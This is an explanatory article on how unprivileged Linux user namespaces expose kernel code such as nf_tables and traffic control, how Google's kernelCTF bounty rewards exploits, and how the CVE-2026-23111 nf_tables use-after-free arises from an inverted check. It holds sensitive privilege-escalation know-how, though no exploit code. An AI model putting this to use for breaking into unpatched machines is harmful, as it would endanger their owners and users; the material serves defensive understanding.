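# Unprivileged user namespaces and which Linux kernel exploits work on real systems

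## How an ordinary program reaches privileged kernel code

An unprivileged user namespace is a Linux feature that lets an ordinary user create an isolated environment and hold an administrator's powers inside it, without an administrator's permission. Containers and application sandboxes rely on this feature. Many published kernel attacks also rely on it, because those powers give access to parts of the kernel, especially the firewall, that an ordinary user cannot otherwise reach. Some Linux systems leave the feature open to everyone and others restrict it, so an exploit can take over one machine and fail on another with the same flaw.

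### System calls and capabilities

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls memory and hardware and decides what each program may do. *Security of OS-level virtualization technologies* (2014) describes memory as divided into kernel space, where the kernel and its drivers run, and user space, which holds applications and background services. A program in user space cannot write to kernel memory or operate a disk on its own. It has to make a system call, in which it passes the kernel a number that identifies a service, along with some arguments, and kernel code does the work. Opening a file and sending a network packet both require system calls.

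Any program, even an untrusted one, can thus make the kernel run code on data that the program supplies, and a mistake in that code can be dangerous. *The Linux IOCTL Census* (Bommarito, 2026) describes the problem for ioctl, a general-purpose system call that carries commands to device drivers. A driver that uses a length without checking it can read or write kernel memory outside the intended buffer. Bommarito decoded 1,289 ioctl commands in a single kernel version. An attacker who can write to kernel memory can often change the kernel's record of the attacker's identity and so become root, the administrator account. This step from an ordinary account or app to full control of the machine is called local privilege escalation. "Local" means that the attacker already runs code on the machine, perhaps through a stolen login or a malicious app.

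On traditional Unix systems, root's processes bypass all the kernel's permission checks, while all other processes are subject to full checking, according to the Linux manual page *capabilities(7)*. Linux divides root's power into separate privileges called capabilities. CAP_NET_ADMIN covers network configuration, including network interfaces, routing tables and the firewall, according to the manual Debian publishes. CAP_SYS_ADMIN is far broader. Bommarito found 512 checks for it in the code that handles ioctl commands, compared with 53 for the next most common capability.

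*The Linux Kernel threat model*, added to the kernel documentation in 2026, sets out what these divisions should guarantee. A user without CAP_NET_ADMIN may not change the network configuration or intercept other users' traffic. The document makes an exception for kernels with user namespaces enabled, where unprivileged users may create a namespace "in which they have all capabilities", subject to some restrictions. It refers readers to a manual page for the details.

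### What a new user namespace grants

A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of something that the whole machine would otherwise share. Processes in a separate network namespace, for instance, have their own network interfaces, routing table and firewall rules. A user namespace does this for user IDs and capabilities. Every process belongs to exactly one user namespace. The machine starts with one, called the initial user namespace, where root has its usual privileges over the whole machine.

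Since Linux 3.8, released in 2013, a process has needed no privilege to create a user namespace. According to the Linux man-pages' *user_namespaces(7)*, when a program running under an ordinary account with the user ID 1000 asks for a new user namespace, the kernel moves the program into it, records user 1000 as the namespace's owner, and gives the program a complete set of capabilities. These capabilities apply only inside the new namespace, and the program has none in the namespace it left.

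The program can then map its user ID from 1000 to 0 in the namespace, so it appears there as root. Without this mapping, it would normally lose its capabilities when it launched another program. But whenever it opens a file, the kernel translates the ID back to 1000 and applies that account's permissions.

Then the program asks for a network namespace. This requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN in the program's own user namespace, a capability it has just acquired. The kernel creates the network namespace and permanently records the new user namespace as its owner. A program may also request both namespaces at once, in which case the kernel creates the user namespace first. When the program submits a firewall rule for its new network namespace, the kernel checks whether the program holds CAP_NET_ADMIN in the user namespace that owns it. The program does, so the kernel accepts the rule. Requests to the traffic-control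 subsystem, which queues, delays and shapes outgoing packets, pass the same check.

If the program had sent the same requests from its original namespaces, the kernel would have refused them because the program lacked CAP_NET_ADMIN over the machine's real network. The program still can't administer that network afterwards. *User Namespaces and Capabilities* (Kerrisk, 2025) explains that a process with a capability in one user namespace also has it in every namespace nested below, but gains nothing in the one above. Namespace root also can't perform some operations because they affect things that no namespace owns. According to the Linux man-pages, these include setting the clock, loading a kernel module and creating a device. Mounting a filesystem from a disk also requires real root.

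Letting a user set firewall rules in an empty private network is reasonable, because the rules affect nobody else. But the kernel processes those rules with the same code it uses for the host's rules, so a memory error in that code can corrupt memory that the whole machine shares.

Edera's *kubernetes finally has user namespace support the shared kernel problem remains* reports that an unprivileged container on kernel 6.18 could reach 8 of 40 kernel operations without user namespaces and 27 with them. Edera sells container isolation and chose the 40 operations itself, so the ratio is a poor guide to the kernel as a whole. There is little dispute, though, that user namespaces expose more of the kernel. Eric Biederman, who developed much of the user namespace code, acknowledged in a May 2024 message that the feature undoubtedly enlarges the attack surface open to unprivileged users (quoted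 in Johansen (2024), *capabilities: user namespace capabilities*). He left open how large or serious the increase is.

### Two permission checks: capable and ns_capable

Whether kernel code treats namespace root like real root depends on which of two functions the developer calls. `capable(CAP_NET_ADMIN)` tests whether the current process holds the capability in the initial user namespace, and therefore over the whole machine. `ns_capable(ns, CAP_NET_ADMIN)` tests whether it holds the capability in a particular user namespace, `ns`. In *linux/kernel/capability.c*, `capable` calls `ns_capable` with the initial namespace as `ns`. Namespace root fails `capable` but passes `ns_capable` for its own namespace.

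Much of the networking code once used the stricter test. In November 2012, Biederman (2012) posted *Make the network stack usable by userns root*, a set of 17 patches that relaxed the test wherever that appeared safe. The aim was to let unprivileged users work with the networking code, although Biederman noted that they would have nobody to communicate with. One patch made a one-line change to the function that receives configuration messages for netfilter, the kernel's packet-filtering framework. It replaced `capable(CAP_NET_ADMIN)` with `ns_capable(net->user_ns, CAP_NET_ADMIN)`, where `net->user_ns` is the user namespace that owns the network.

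nf_tables, the newer rule engine within netfilter and the source of many later exploits, did not yet exist. It arrived in Linux 3.13 and takes its configuration through the same entry point, so ordinary users with a namespace could reach it from the start. Traffic control followed in May 2014, when Graber (2014), in *net: Allow tc changes in user namespaces*, switched its remaining checks to `ns_capable` so that unprivileged containers could use it.

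`ns_capable` is the right check only if the object a request changes belongs to the namespace. One netfilter component, which guesses a remote computer's operating system from its packets, used a list of known fingerprints shared by every network namespace on the machine. The kernel checked the caller's privileges only in the caller's own namespace, so an unprivileged user could edit the list for everyone. Cernekee fixed this by adding calls to `capable`. Memory errors are harder to deal with because the code behind a correct check can still be faulty.

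### Four conditions for reaching a flaw

A flaw is reachable if an attacker with a stated starting position can make the kernel on a stated system run the flawed code. Four conditions have to hold together:

1. The kernel contains the code, either built in or shipped as a module, a separate file that the kernel can load while running.
2. If the code is in a module, the module is already loaded or the kernel loads it on demand.
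3. The process's seccomp filter and the system's security module permit the interface that leads to the code.
4. The process holds, or can obtain, whatever capability the code requires.

An exploit fails if the kernel lacks the code it targets. Dubroca (2023), in *Old bug, shallow bug*, reports that more than 60% of the exploits submitted to kernelCTF, Google's bounty program for Linux kernel exploits, targeted io_uring, a subsystem for fast input and output, and that Google then removed io_uring from the kernels it built for the program. An io_uring exploit can't work on those kernels, but it could still work on Ubuntu, where Dubroca found io_uring open to unprivileged users.

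Namespace root cannot load a kernel module of its choice, but if it sends a netfilter message that needs a missing module, the Linux kernel requests that module itself. Any user could trigger this until Welte (2005), in *[NETFILTER] nfnetlink*, made it require CAP_NET_ADMIN. Since Biederman's patch, namespace root passes that check. If nf_tables is on disk as a module, anyone who can create the two namespaces can therefore usually get it loaded. If the administrator has blocked the module from loading, the request fails, the kernel answers the message with an error, and an nf_tables bug cannot be reached.

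A seccomp filter is a small program that the kernel runs each time a particular process makes a system call. It takes the call's number and arguments as input and can reject the call. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) gives the example of CVE-2017-7308, a kernel bug that an attacker can trigger only by using two system calls, one that opens a network socket and one that sets its options. A process whose filter forbids either call cannot reach the bug, but an unfiltered process on the same machine may still reach it. A filter can forbid a whole type of socket, but it cannot read the messages that a program sends through a socket it has allowed.

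A Linux security module, such as SELinux or AppArmor, enforces a system-wide policy that can depend on which program is acting and on what. Both `capable` and `ns_capable` call the security module before returning a result, so a policy can deny a capability that the namespace rules would have granted. Ordinary file permissions can also stop a program from reaching the kernel through a device file. Bommarito's census covers 337 kernel source files that handle ioctl commands. Of these, 50 require a capability over the whole machine, 6 are experimental drivers, and 281 have no such barrier. Bommarito treats the 281 as an upper bound on what an unprivileged user can reach, since the census does not determine device file permissions and many device files may be accessible only to root.

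Linux systems differ most often in whether an ordinary program can get the capability. Solar Designer (2024) notes in *Linux: Disabling network namespaces* that many kernel vulnerabilities, including the netfilter bug CVE-2024-1086, require CAP_NET_ADMIN in a namespace. On a machine where ordinary users cannot create user namespaces, an ordinary account cannot get that capability, so it cannot reach CVE-2024-1086. Noack (2026), in *Landlock: Namespace and capability control*, quotes the developer Mickaël Salaün, who lists four more bugs that attackers can exploit only with capabilities from a user namespace. Two are in netfilter, one is in the code that mounts filesystems, and one is in cgroups, the kernel's system for limiting the resources a process may use.

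Kernel developers can also close a feature to namespace root by requiring privilege over the whole machine. In May 2026, Westphal posted *netfilter: disable payload mangling in userns*, a patch that blocks firewall operations that rewrite packet contents unless the network belongs to the initial user namespace. These rewrites can invalidate earlier header checks that other networking code relies on. With the patch, exploiting a bug that depends on such a rewrite requires real root rather than namespace root. After repeated attacks, the developers of eBPF, which runs small user-supplied programs inside the kernel, went further and disabled unprivileged use by default (*The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel*, 2024).

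Dubroca's own exploit met all four conditions. It targeted CVE-2023-35001, an nf_tables bug, on the Ubuntu desktop at the 2023 Pwn2Own hacking contest in Vancouver. Ubuntu shipped the module and let unprivileged users create user namespaces, and the policy didn't block the exploit. According to Dubroca, most distributions exposed a fairly restricted attack surface by default, whereas on Ubuntu a user namespace opened it completely.

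### Exploitability and exposure

An attack requires getting the kernel to run flawed code, but that alone is not enough. The bug that Dubroca used allowed memory access only two bytes at a time, within a few dozen bytes of the end of one array. The kernel also places its code at unpredictable addresses, so an attacker must first locate it. A flaw's exploitability, meaning whether someone can overcome such obstacles and use it to control the machine, depends on the flaw, the memory protections in that particular kernel build, and the attacker's skill. The Linux kernel documentation also distinguishes flaws from these protections, which it describes as extra measures against existing bugs. It does not count the failure of a protection as a vulnerability in itself.

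A system's exposure to a flaw depends on whether its kernel has been patched. CVE-2023-35001 was in nf_tables for nine years, but a machine stopped being vulnerable to it once its administrator installed a fixed kernel, even if every user there could still create namespaces and write firewall rules. Under the kernel's threat model, administrators are responsible for patching, and outdated kernels are out of scope. Reachability is whether an attacker could get to the flaw on a kernel that still has it. It tends to change only when the system's configuration does, while exposure can change with every update.

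### Why ordinary users may create namespaces at all

Creating a network namespace requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN, so a program that isolated part of itself this way used to need either root's powers or a helper that had them, and a bug in such a helper could give an attacker control of the machine. Unprivileged user namespaces remove that need. Chrome and Firefox use them to isolate the processes that handle web pages from the rest of the system. Flatpak, which packages desktop applications for Linux, builds its sandboxes with Bubblewrap, a tool that relies on them, and prevents the applications inside from creating further namespaces. Podman and Docker both offer rootless containers, which run under an ordinary account while the software inside appears to run as root. If that software escapes the container, it will probably have only an unprivileged user ID on the host, according to iximiuz Labs,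 a site that teaches container technology. This protects against mistakes in the container's setup and bugs in the container software, but it may increase the risk from kernel vulnerabilities because the namespace exposes more kernel code to attack.

Salaün makes a similar complaint about distributions that block user namespaces entirely, because they lose a useful means of isolation along with the risk. Narrower restrictions also draw objections. In November 2025, the developer Cong Wang proposed restricting one traffic-control feature to the initial user namespace. The feature duplicates packets to simulate a bad network and had a known security problem. In *net_sched: Prevent using netem duplication in non-initial user namespace*, Kicinski (2025) replied by asking why anyone was confident that the change would not break existing setups. Kicinski was fairly sure that Meta used user namespaces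 but did not know whether any of its workloads combined them with packet duplication.

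## Google's kernelCTF bounty and what its rules reward

kernelCTF is Google's bounty program for Linux kernel exploits. To collect a reward, a researcher has to take over a test machine that Google runs and then publish the exploit. Other people now use the published entries as a corpus of bugs with working exploits. *ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark that measures whether AI agents can write exploits, takes some of its tasks from this corpus. Google strongly influences what the corpus contains by deciding which kernels to offer, which features to leave switched on and what each kind of exploit earns.

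### From a Kubernetes bounty to a kernel bounty

The program started under the name kCTF. In 2020 Google added it to its existing bug bounties so that researchers would test Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), its service for running containers, and the Linux kernel underneath. CTF stands for "capture the flag", a type of hacking contest in which attackers prove success by reading a secret string, the flag. In November 2021 Vela (2021), in *Paying Leets and Sweets for Linux Kernel privescs and k8s escapes*, announced that Google would triple the rewards for three months. It would pay $31,337 for exploiting a flaw that already had a patch, and $50,337 for an unpatched flaw or a new technique. (The odd sums are a joke: 31337 is hacker spelling for "elite".)

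Google received nine submissions in those three months and paid out more than $175,000. *Roses are red, Violets are blue* (Vela, 2022) extended the offer to the end of 2022 and set three bonuses of $20,000 each. One was for zero-days, flaws that nobody had yet fixed or disclosed. (A one-day is an exploit for a flaw that is already public.) The other two were for novel techniques and for exploits that did not require unprivileged user namespaces.

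Google's test lab allowed unprivileged user namespaces, so its staff had to check by hand whether each exploit still worked without them. By early 2022, Google was already paying $20,000 more for exploits that did. Google's reason, Vela explained, was that the default seccomp policy for containers blocks these namespaces unless the container has CAP_SYS_ADMIN, so many real containers would stop exploits that need them.

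In August 2022, Google raised the maximum reward to $133,337 and introduced experimental kernel defenses for researchers to attack. *Our learnings from 42 Linux kernel exploits, we are limiting io_uring* (Koczka, 2023) put the total paid by June 2023 at $1.8 million, or about $43,000 per exploit if all the money went to the 42 in the title. In the same announcement, Google moved kernel exploits into a new program, kernelCTF, which focused on the latest stable kernel and Google's defenses instead of GKE. Flaws in Kubernetes itself stayed with kCTF.

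### What a captured flag proves

*I Missed One TLB Shootdown* (Anand, 2026) describes the test from the entrant's side. Google boots a specific kernel build in a virtual machine and runs the entrant's program as user 1000, an ordinary account, inside a sandbox called NsJail. The flag is outside the sandbox, where only the machine's real root can read it. The program has to take control of the kernel, because being root inside a user namespace doesn't give it access to the flag.

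A flag is therefore very good evidence that an ordinary process could reach the flaw and use it to become root on that kernel build, with that configuration. Anand limits the claim, noting that the attack never left the virtual machine, that the bug and its fix were already public, and that one captured flag does not establish a success rate.

Exploits vary a lot in how well they carry over to other systems. Bad Epoll is a 2026 flaw in epoll, the kernel feature that lets a program wait for input from many sources at once. *CVE-2026-46242 ("Bad Epoll") local privilege escalation on Linux, including Android* (Schaumann, 2026) reproduces a July 2026 summary by the flaw's discoverers. They had working exploits for two kernelCTF targets, with success rates of 99% and 98%. On a Pixel 10 phone, they could trigger the flaw but had not yet gained root.

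By contrast, OtterSec's *OtterRoot* (2024) describes a netfilter exploit that ran on the kernelCTF machine and, without recompiling, on various other kernel builds. But because it attacks netfilter, it still needs a system where an ordinary user can get CAP_NET_ADMIN.

### The three targets

Google's kernelCTF rules listed three targets when the main one was about to move from Linux 6.1 to 6.6.

The long-term target runs the latest long-term support (LTS) kernel, a release that developers keep patching for years. Google builds it with the settings of Container-Optimized OS (COS), the Linux system on GKE machines, but turns off io_uring and, from kernel version 6.6 on, nf_tables. A new version replaces the old one every two to four weeks.

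The COS target is closer to what GKE customers run. Google uses the live COS configuration, changes only what the contest requires, and leaves both io_uring and nf_tables enabled. It offers two COS versions at a time.

The mitigation target is a kernel with Google's experimental defenses. Zer0Con's *Exploiting a Missed Linux Kernel Patch in a KernelCTF Instance* (2024), a conference talk abstract, lists three: CONFIG_SLAB_VIRTUAL, CONFIG_KMALLOC_SPLIT_VARSIZE and CONFIG_RANDOM_KMALLOC_CACHES, all of which change how the kernel allocates memory. Google updates this target far less often than the others, so bugs fixed elsewhere remain in it and researchers can focus on bypassing the defenses. An exploit must clearly bypass them and succeed at least 70% of the time. KAIST Hacking Lab's *One shot, Triple kill* describes the first submission to beat all three targets with a single bug, which already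 had a patch.

The target kernels are newer now than when Google wrote those rules. Bad Epoll's exploits were for LTS 6.12.67 and COS 121, and Anand's was for LTS 6.12.96. The mitigation target was on its fourth version, based on Linux 6.6, when researcher Quang Le exploited CVE-2025-38617 on it, according to *Dirty Ptrace*, a Telegram page that collects kernel security research.

Quang Le's exploit uses CVE-2025-38617, a bug in packet sockets, which send and receive raw network packets. Calif's *A Race Within A Race* explains that an attacker needs the capability CAP_NET_RAW and can get it through a user namespace. The mitigation target must therefore still have allowed ordinary users to create user namespaces in 2025.

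### What it costs an exploit to need a namespace

Google pays a base reward of $21,337 for an exploit on the long-term target. It adds $10,000 for stability if at least 90% of runs capture the flag and Google doesn't have to supply the kernel's location in memory. It also adds $20,000 if the exploit works without unprivileged user namespaces, and $20,000 if the bug is a zero-day. A successful exploit on COS earns $21,000 if it uses neither user namespaces nor io_uring, and $10,500 if it uses either.

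For a stable zero-day exploit that works on both the long-term target and COS, the sums are as follows.

| Part of the reward | Works without a user namespace | Needs a user namespace |
|---|---|---|
| Base, long-term target | $21,337 | $21,337 |
| Stability | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| No user namespaces | $20,000 | $0 |
| Zero-day | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| COS | $21,000 | $10,500 |
| **Total** | **$92,337** | **$61,837** |

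The larger total matches two rewards from 2026. Nebula Security's *IonStack part II* (2026) reports that Google paid $92,337 for GhostLock, a flaw in the kernel's locking code that an attacker can reach without a user namespace. gHale's *Linux Kernel Bug Could Elevate Privileges* (2026) reports the same sum for Bad Epoll.

Older rewards fit the rules almost as well. The independent researcher Kim lists three. A zero-day exploit of CVE-2024-41010, on the long-term target alone, earned $51,337, the base reward plus the stability and zero-day bonuses. Kim evidently did not get the bonus for avoiding user namespaces. The other two exploits also worked on COS and earned $71,337 and $81,337, each $1,000 less than the nearest total under the rules. Perhaps Google paid $20,000 for COS at that time.

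Another calculation also gives $92,337. Bad Epoll's discoverers describe the program as paying "$71,337+" for a kernel exploit, and $71,337 is what the long-term target pays with every bonus in the table. If Google now uses that as the starting reward, the 2026 rewards would come out the same, and $61,837 would be an amount Google used to offer.

Most of the corpus comes from the years when the older prices applied. Under them, an exploit that needed a user namespace earned $30,500 less than one that didn't, a reduction of about a third. If two bugs take equal effort to exploit and only one needs a namespace, the other pays 1.49 times as much. A researcher would then expect to earn more from the namespace bug only if the chance of finishing its exploit before anyone else were about 1.5 times as high. That might well be the case in a subsystem with dozens of published exploits to learn from.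 The discount probably moved some effort toward bugs that more real systems expose, but exploits that needed a user namespace still earned a lot of money.

### io_uring, then nf_tables, then traffic control

In the year to June 2023, 60% of submissions exploited io_uring, and these earned around $1 million, according to Koczka. Every submission that bypassed the experimental defenses used io_uring. Google concluded that only trusted components should use it. The company disabled io_uring on ChromeOS and its production servers, and blocked Android apps from using it.

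Google removed io_uring from only part of the bounty and kept it on COS at the lower rate, so whether an io_uring exploit works on kernelCTF depends on the target.

nf_tables had a similar history. The Zer0Con abstract counts nearly 40 flags from kernelCTF submissions that exploited nf_tables, and adds that attackers also used nf_tables bugs at the Pwn2Own contests of 2022 and 2023. Google then dropped nf_tables from the long-term target as well. It had done so by August 2024, when Chen (2024), in *Clash, Burn, and Exploit*, told the DEF CON conference about rushing to finish an exploit before the removal. It was the last nf_tables exploit on that target.

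The removal reduced rewards for nf_tables exploits far more than the discount for user namespaces did. Leaving the mitigation target aside, a stable nf_tables zero-day could previously earn $61,837 from the long-term and COS targets together. Afterwards it could earn only $10,500, a cut of 83%, because only COS was left and the other bonuses don't apply there. This gave researchers good reason to look elsewhere, so a drop in nf_tables entries after 2024 would be poor evidence that the code had become safer.

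Traffic control, which kernel developers call net/sched, had been a hot topic on the bounty since 2023, according to larryxi (2024) in *RWCTF 6th RIPTC Write-up*. h0mbre, in *Patch-Gapping the Google Container-Optimized OS for $0*, later noticed that many recent entries used net/sched bugs, and so started reading its patches.

These shifts also changed how much of the corpus depends on user namespaces. Where io_uring is enabled, an ordinary program can generally use it without a user namespace. Configuring nf_tables or traffic control requires CAP_NET_ADMIN, which an ordinary user can get only inside a user namespace. So removing io_uring from the long-term target probably raised the share of new entries that need a user namespace, and removing nf_tables probably lowered it again. Samples from 2022 and early 2024 could therefore lead to very different estimates of how many exploits work on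 a system that blocks namespaces.

### Counting entries that need a user namespace

Submissions, flags and bugs are easy to confuse. Google treats the three targets separately and rewards the first submission for a bug on each. One bug can therefore earn three flags, and 40 rewarded flags could come from as few as 14 bugs. Anand's September 2026 submission was numbered 659, while Bad Epoll's discoverers had counted roughly 130 exploited vulnerabilities two months earlier. If Google numbers submissions in order, there have been about five for every bug. Bugs are the better unit for judging which flaws a system exposes, since a second exploit for the same bug usually adds little.

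Google publishes the data needed for a proper count. A public spreadsheet lists submissions with the affected subsystem and the patch. A separate repository holds the published exploits, each with a metadata file, in folders named after the bug and the targets, such as "CVE-2023-1872_lts_cos". Google also asks researchers to explain how their exploit uses namespaces and why it requires them.

That explanation matters because an exploit can use a user namespace without strictly needing one. It may create one only to reach kernel objects that make memory easier to arrange. Counting the exploits that create a namespace would then overstate the number of bugs that require one. In 2022, Google staff manually tested whether an exploit worked without namespaces, which is closer to the right measure. But even if an exploit fails that test, someone else may be able to exploit the same bug without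 a namespace.

The only published estimate of how much of the corpus applies to a particular kind of system comes from Bad Epoll's discoverers, who reckon that about ten of the roughly 130 bugs, or 8%, are candidates for gaining root on Android. They don't list the bugs or state their criteria in their summary, and they were arguing that their own bug was unusual. The figure also doesn't directly measure how much user namespaces matter, since a bug may fail on Android just because the code it attacks is missing.

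Nine bugs from 2024 to mid-2026 can be sorted from what researchers have written about them and the rewards they earned.

| Bug | Needs a user namespace? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-26809 | Yes | It is in netfilter, which requires CAP_NET_ADMIN |
| CVE-2024-41010 | Probably | Kim's reward did not include the bonus |
| Traffic-control bug that h0mbre studied | Yes | Traffic control requires CAP_NET_ADMIN |
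| CVE-2025-38617 | Yes | Calif describes getting CAP_NET_RAW this way |
| CVE-2024-50264 | No | An independent analysis of the bug confirms it |
| CVE-2025-21756 | Probably not | Kim's reward is too high without the bonus |
| CVE-2026-43074 | No | It is in epoll, which any program can use |
| CVE-2026-46242 (Bad Epoll) | No | It is in epoll |
| CVE-2026-43499 (GhostLock) | No | Nebula Security states it |

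Four of the nine bugs need a user namespace, or probably do. This share is not a reliable estimate for the corpus, because the corpus is more than ten times larger and researchers are more likely to publicize a bug that works nearly everywhere. The nine are still enough to show that both kinds are well represented. None of the three bugs from 2026 needs a namespace, but three famous bugs are too few to show a trend.

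### First come, first served

Google rewards only the first submission for each kernel version on the long-term target. It releases a new version every two to four weeks, so it can reward at most 13 to 26 submissions a year. The number of rewards therefore depends heavily on Google's release schedule, and a year with twice as many exploitable bugs would not produce twice as many rewards.

The race for slots favors bugs that someone can exploit quickly. h0mbre found a traffic-control patch whose description included a way to trigger the flaw, and saw that the contest's COS kernel did not have the patch yet. h0mbre worked a few hours at a time in the evenings and lost the slot to another entrant who finished a few hours earlier. h0mbre was not sure that the bug would have qualified anyway, because it had already appeared in the program as a zero-day.

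Google also doesn't pay twice for the same bug on the same target, even after the kernel version changes. If one patch fixes several flaws, Google assumes they share a root cause and treats later submissions as duplicates. This limits duplicates in the rewarded part of the corpus, but it also means that a bug counts the same whether dozens of people could have exploited it or a single expert barely managed to.

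Collisions also affect researchers outside the contest. Positive Technologies' *Kernel-hack-drill and a new approach to exploiting CVE-2024-50264 in the Linux kernel* describes a researcher who was working on that bug when Kim and a partner exploited it on kernelCTF. The resulting patch broke the researcher's prototype. The bug had been in the kernel since 2016, in code for communication between virtual machines and their hosts. Exploiting it doesn't require a user namespace.

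Publishing an exploit also takes time. Google recommends waiting 30 days after a bug becomes public before releasing the exploit, and pays only after accepting it into the repository. Anand's exploit had captured its flag, but the request to add it to the repository was still open in mid-September 2026. A copy of the repository downloaded then would not have included the exploit, although the spreadsheet already listed its number.

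### Researchers follow one another

Google publishes exploits so that researchers can learn from each other. h0mbre reads other entries to see which subsystems are producing bugs and to borrow techniques. larryxi started from an article about a bug in a traffic-control file, which the kernel developers had fixed by deleting the file, and searched the old version for more bugs. OtterSec's researcher watched for patches in subsystems known for exploitable bugs and soon found the netfilter one. u1f383 (2025) wrote *analyze linux kernel 1 day 0aeb54ac* in October 2025 because a friend asked about the bug behind the then-latest one-day slot. That bug was in the kernel's code for TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic.

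A subsystem can become prominent in the corpus partly because it was prominent already, since the first few exploits make the next ones easier to write. People keep going back until the bugs get scarce or Google turns the subsystem off. A good counterargument is that attackers read the same write-ups. If criminals also concentrate on nf_tables because the techniques are public, the corpus may fairly represent what they would try, even if it is a poor guide to where the kernel's flaws are. But criminals choose which machines to break into, while a kernelCTF entrant has to beat Google's machine and has no reason to care whether Ubuntu or Red Hat would have blocked the exploit.

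Some kinds of bug can hardly get into the corpus. The test machine is virtual, so entrants can't exploit flaws in drivers for phone chips or graphics cards. According to Zero Day Engineering's *Linux Kernel*, a glossary of kernel terms, Google also builds the kernel so that it does not interrupt its own code to run something else. That rules out some race conditions, which are bugs that appear only when two operations overlap in a particular order. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched* mentions two exploitable flaws in the kernel's performance-monitoring code. Attackers could reach them on physical Intel machines with a permissive setting, on Red Hat-based and Arch systems but not Debian-based ones. A kernelCTF entrant probably could not use them.

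Zero-days submitted to a competing contest are also missing, at least at first. Google does not accept a bug as a zero-day if the researcher has reported it to anyone except the kernel's security team, and it gives Pwn2Own as an example. Once the fix is public, someone may enter the bug as a one-day.

### AI-assisted submissions

AI systems have started to find these bugs, and may also be changing which ones are found. VEGA, Nebula Security's bug-finding system, found GhostLock, which had been in the kernel for 15 years. Mythos, an Anthropic model, found CVE-2026-43074 in the epoll code, and an independent researcher later submitted a one-day exploit for it to kernelCTF. Human researchers found Bad Epoll in the same code. A single change in 2023 had introduced both epoll flaws. The researchers suggest that Mythos missed Bad Epoll because triggering it requires two operations to collide within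 a gap of about six machine instructions, and because the kernel's main memory-error detector usually does not report it.

All three bugs are in basic features that programs use without special privileges. AI systems that can read old code may not shift the corpus toward such bugs, which work on most systems, because AI has also helped find a bug that attackers can exploit only with unprivileged user namespaces. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Lee Jia Jie, an intern at the security firm STAR Labs with no earlier experience of kernel work, used AI to find this traffic-control bug, CVE-2026-53264, and to make it trigger more reliably. Lee had prepared the exploit for a different contest, TyphoonPwn 2026, so it is not evidence about kernelCTF entries, but the same methods would work for either contest.

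KyleBot, an AI system, had independently reported the same bug two days before TyphoonPwn. If AI systems and the people using them tend to search the same code in similar ways, more bugs will be found by several parties at once. Under kernelCTF's rules, only the first finder would earn the reward on a given target, so a count of rewarded bugs would not show how many others had found the same flaw.

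## CVE-2026-23111, an nf_tables bug reached through a user namespace

CVE-2026-23111 is a memory error in nf_tables that lets an ordinary user become root on unpatched Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL) systems. Kernel developers fixed it in February 2026 by deleting one exclamation mark. As with several other nf_tables bugs, the kernel incorrectly tracks which parts of a firewall are still in use. An ordinary user needs a user namespace to reach the bug.

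### Tables, chains, rules and sets

An nf_tables configuration consists of objects that refer to one another. A table groups the other objects, including chains, which hold rules. The kernel runs some chains whenever a packet reaches a certain point, such as its arrival from the network, and others only when a rule sends a packet to them. Each rule is a sequence of small operations called expressions. One expression might read a packet's destination port, the next compare it with 22, and a third issue a verdict, such as accept or drop.

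A set holds values that rules can look up, so a single rule can check a packet against thousands of blocked addresses. A map is a set that attaches a result to each value. The result can be a verdict that sends the packet to another chain, so an administrator could use a map to send web traffic to one chain and mail to another. A map may also have a catch-all element, which is the default entry for packets that match no other element.

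Programs configure all of this through netlink, a kernel interface that carries structured messages over a socket. A message can, for example, create a table, add a rule or delete a set. The kernel must not delete an object that another object still needs, so it keeps a use counter for each chain. Adding a map element that sends packets to a chain raises the chain's counter by one, and removing the element lowers it by one. The kernel allows a chain to be deleted only when its counter is zero.

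### Undoing a failed batch

A half-loaded firewall could block or admit the wrong traffic, so a program can send its changes as a batch, which the kernel applies either completely or not at all. Openwall's *Use-After-Free in Netfilter nf_tables when processing batch requests* (2023), a report on an earlier bug in this code, explains that the kernel checks each operation against the state that the previous ones would produce. If a batch creates a chain and then adds a rule to it, the rule has to pass the check even though the chain is not yet live.

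The kernel does this by tracking two versions of the configuration, called the current and the next generation. An object about to be deleted is active in the current generation and inactive in the next, and a new object is the reverse (STAR Labs, 2023). The kernel adjusts the use counters before the switch to the next generation, while it is still working through the batch.

If every operation succeeds, the kernel commits the batch and the next generation takes effect. If one fails, the kernel follows what OtterSec calls the abort path, undoing the preparatory work and skipping the commit. It must reverse each change exactly, so a counter it lowered during preparation must go back up, and an element it marked inactive must become active again. Most batches from ordinary firewall tools presumably succeed, so a mistake in the abort path can go unnoticed for years.

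### The inverted check

Suppose a map's catch-all element sends packets to a chain, and nothing else refers to that chain. The chain's use counter is then 1. When a batch of operations includes deleting the map, the kernel marks the element inactive and lowers the counter to 0. If a later operation in the same batch fails, the kernel has to keep the map, so it should reactivate the element and return the counter to 1.

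The kernel did this correctly for ordinary map elements, skipping those that were already active and restoring the inactive ones. Catch-all elements have their own function, in which the test was reversed, so it skipped the inactive elements and processed the active ones. The map therefore survived with its catch-all element still pointing to the chain, while the chain's counter stayed at 0. The kernel would then let someone delete the chain and would free its memory, although the map still referred to it. When the kernel next followed that reference, it read memory that might by then hold something else, which is called a use-after-free.

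Andrew Fasano of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote the patch, and Westphal signed off on it. It removes the stray "!" so that the catch-all function performs the same check as its counterpart. Fasano warned in the patch description that an unprivileged user could exploit the flaw to gain root on distributions that enable both user namespaces and nf_tables.

An earlier fix introduced the faulty test. Fasano traced it to a change in how nf_tables drops references held by map elements, and Miggo, a security company, connects it with the fix for CVE-2023-4244, a reference-count bug from 2023. Ubuntu 22.04 and Debian 11 both had the flaw even though their kernels predate 2023, so maintainers must have copied the fix into those kernels and introduced the new bug with it.

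### The patch and the public exploits

The fix appeared on February 5, 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026). The security firm FuzzingLabs published a working root exploit ten weeks later, on April 16. The vulnerability research company Exodus Intelligence published a detailed account of another root exploit on June 8. Exodus researcher Oliver Sieber had found the bug in early 2025, so at least one outsider knew of it for about a year before the patch.

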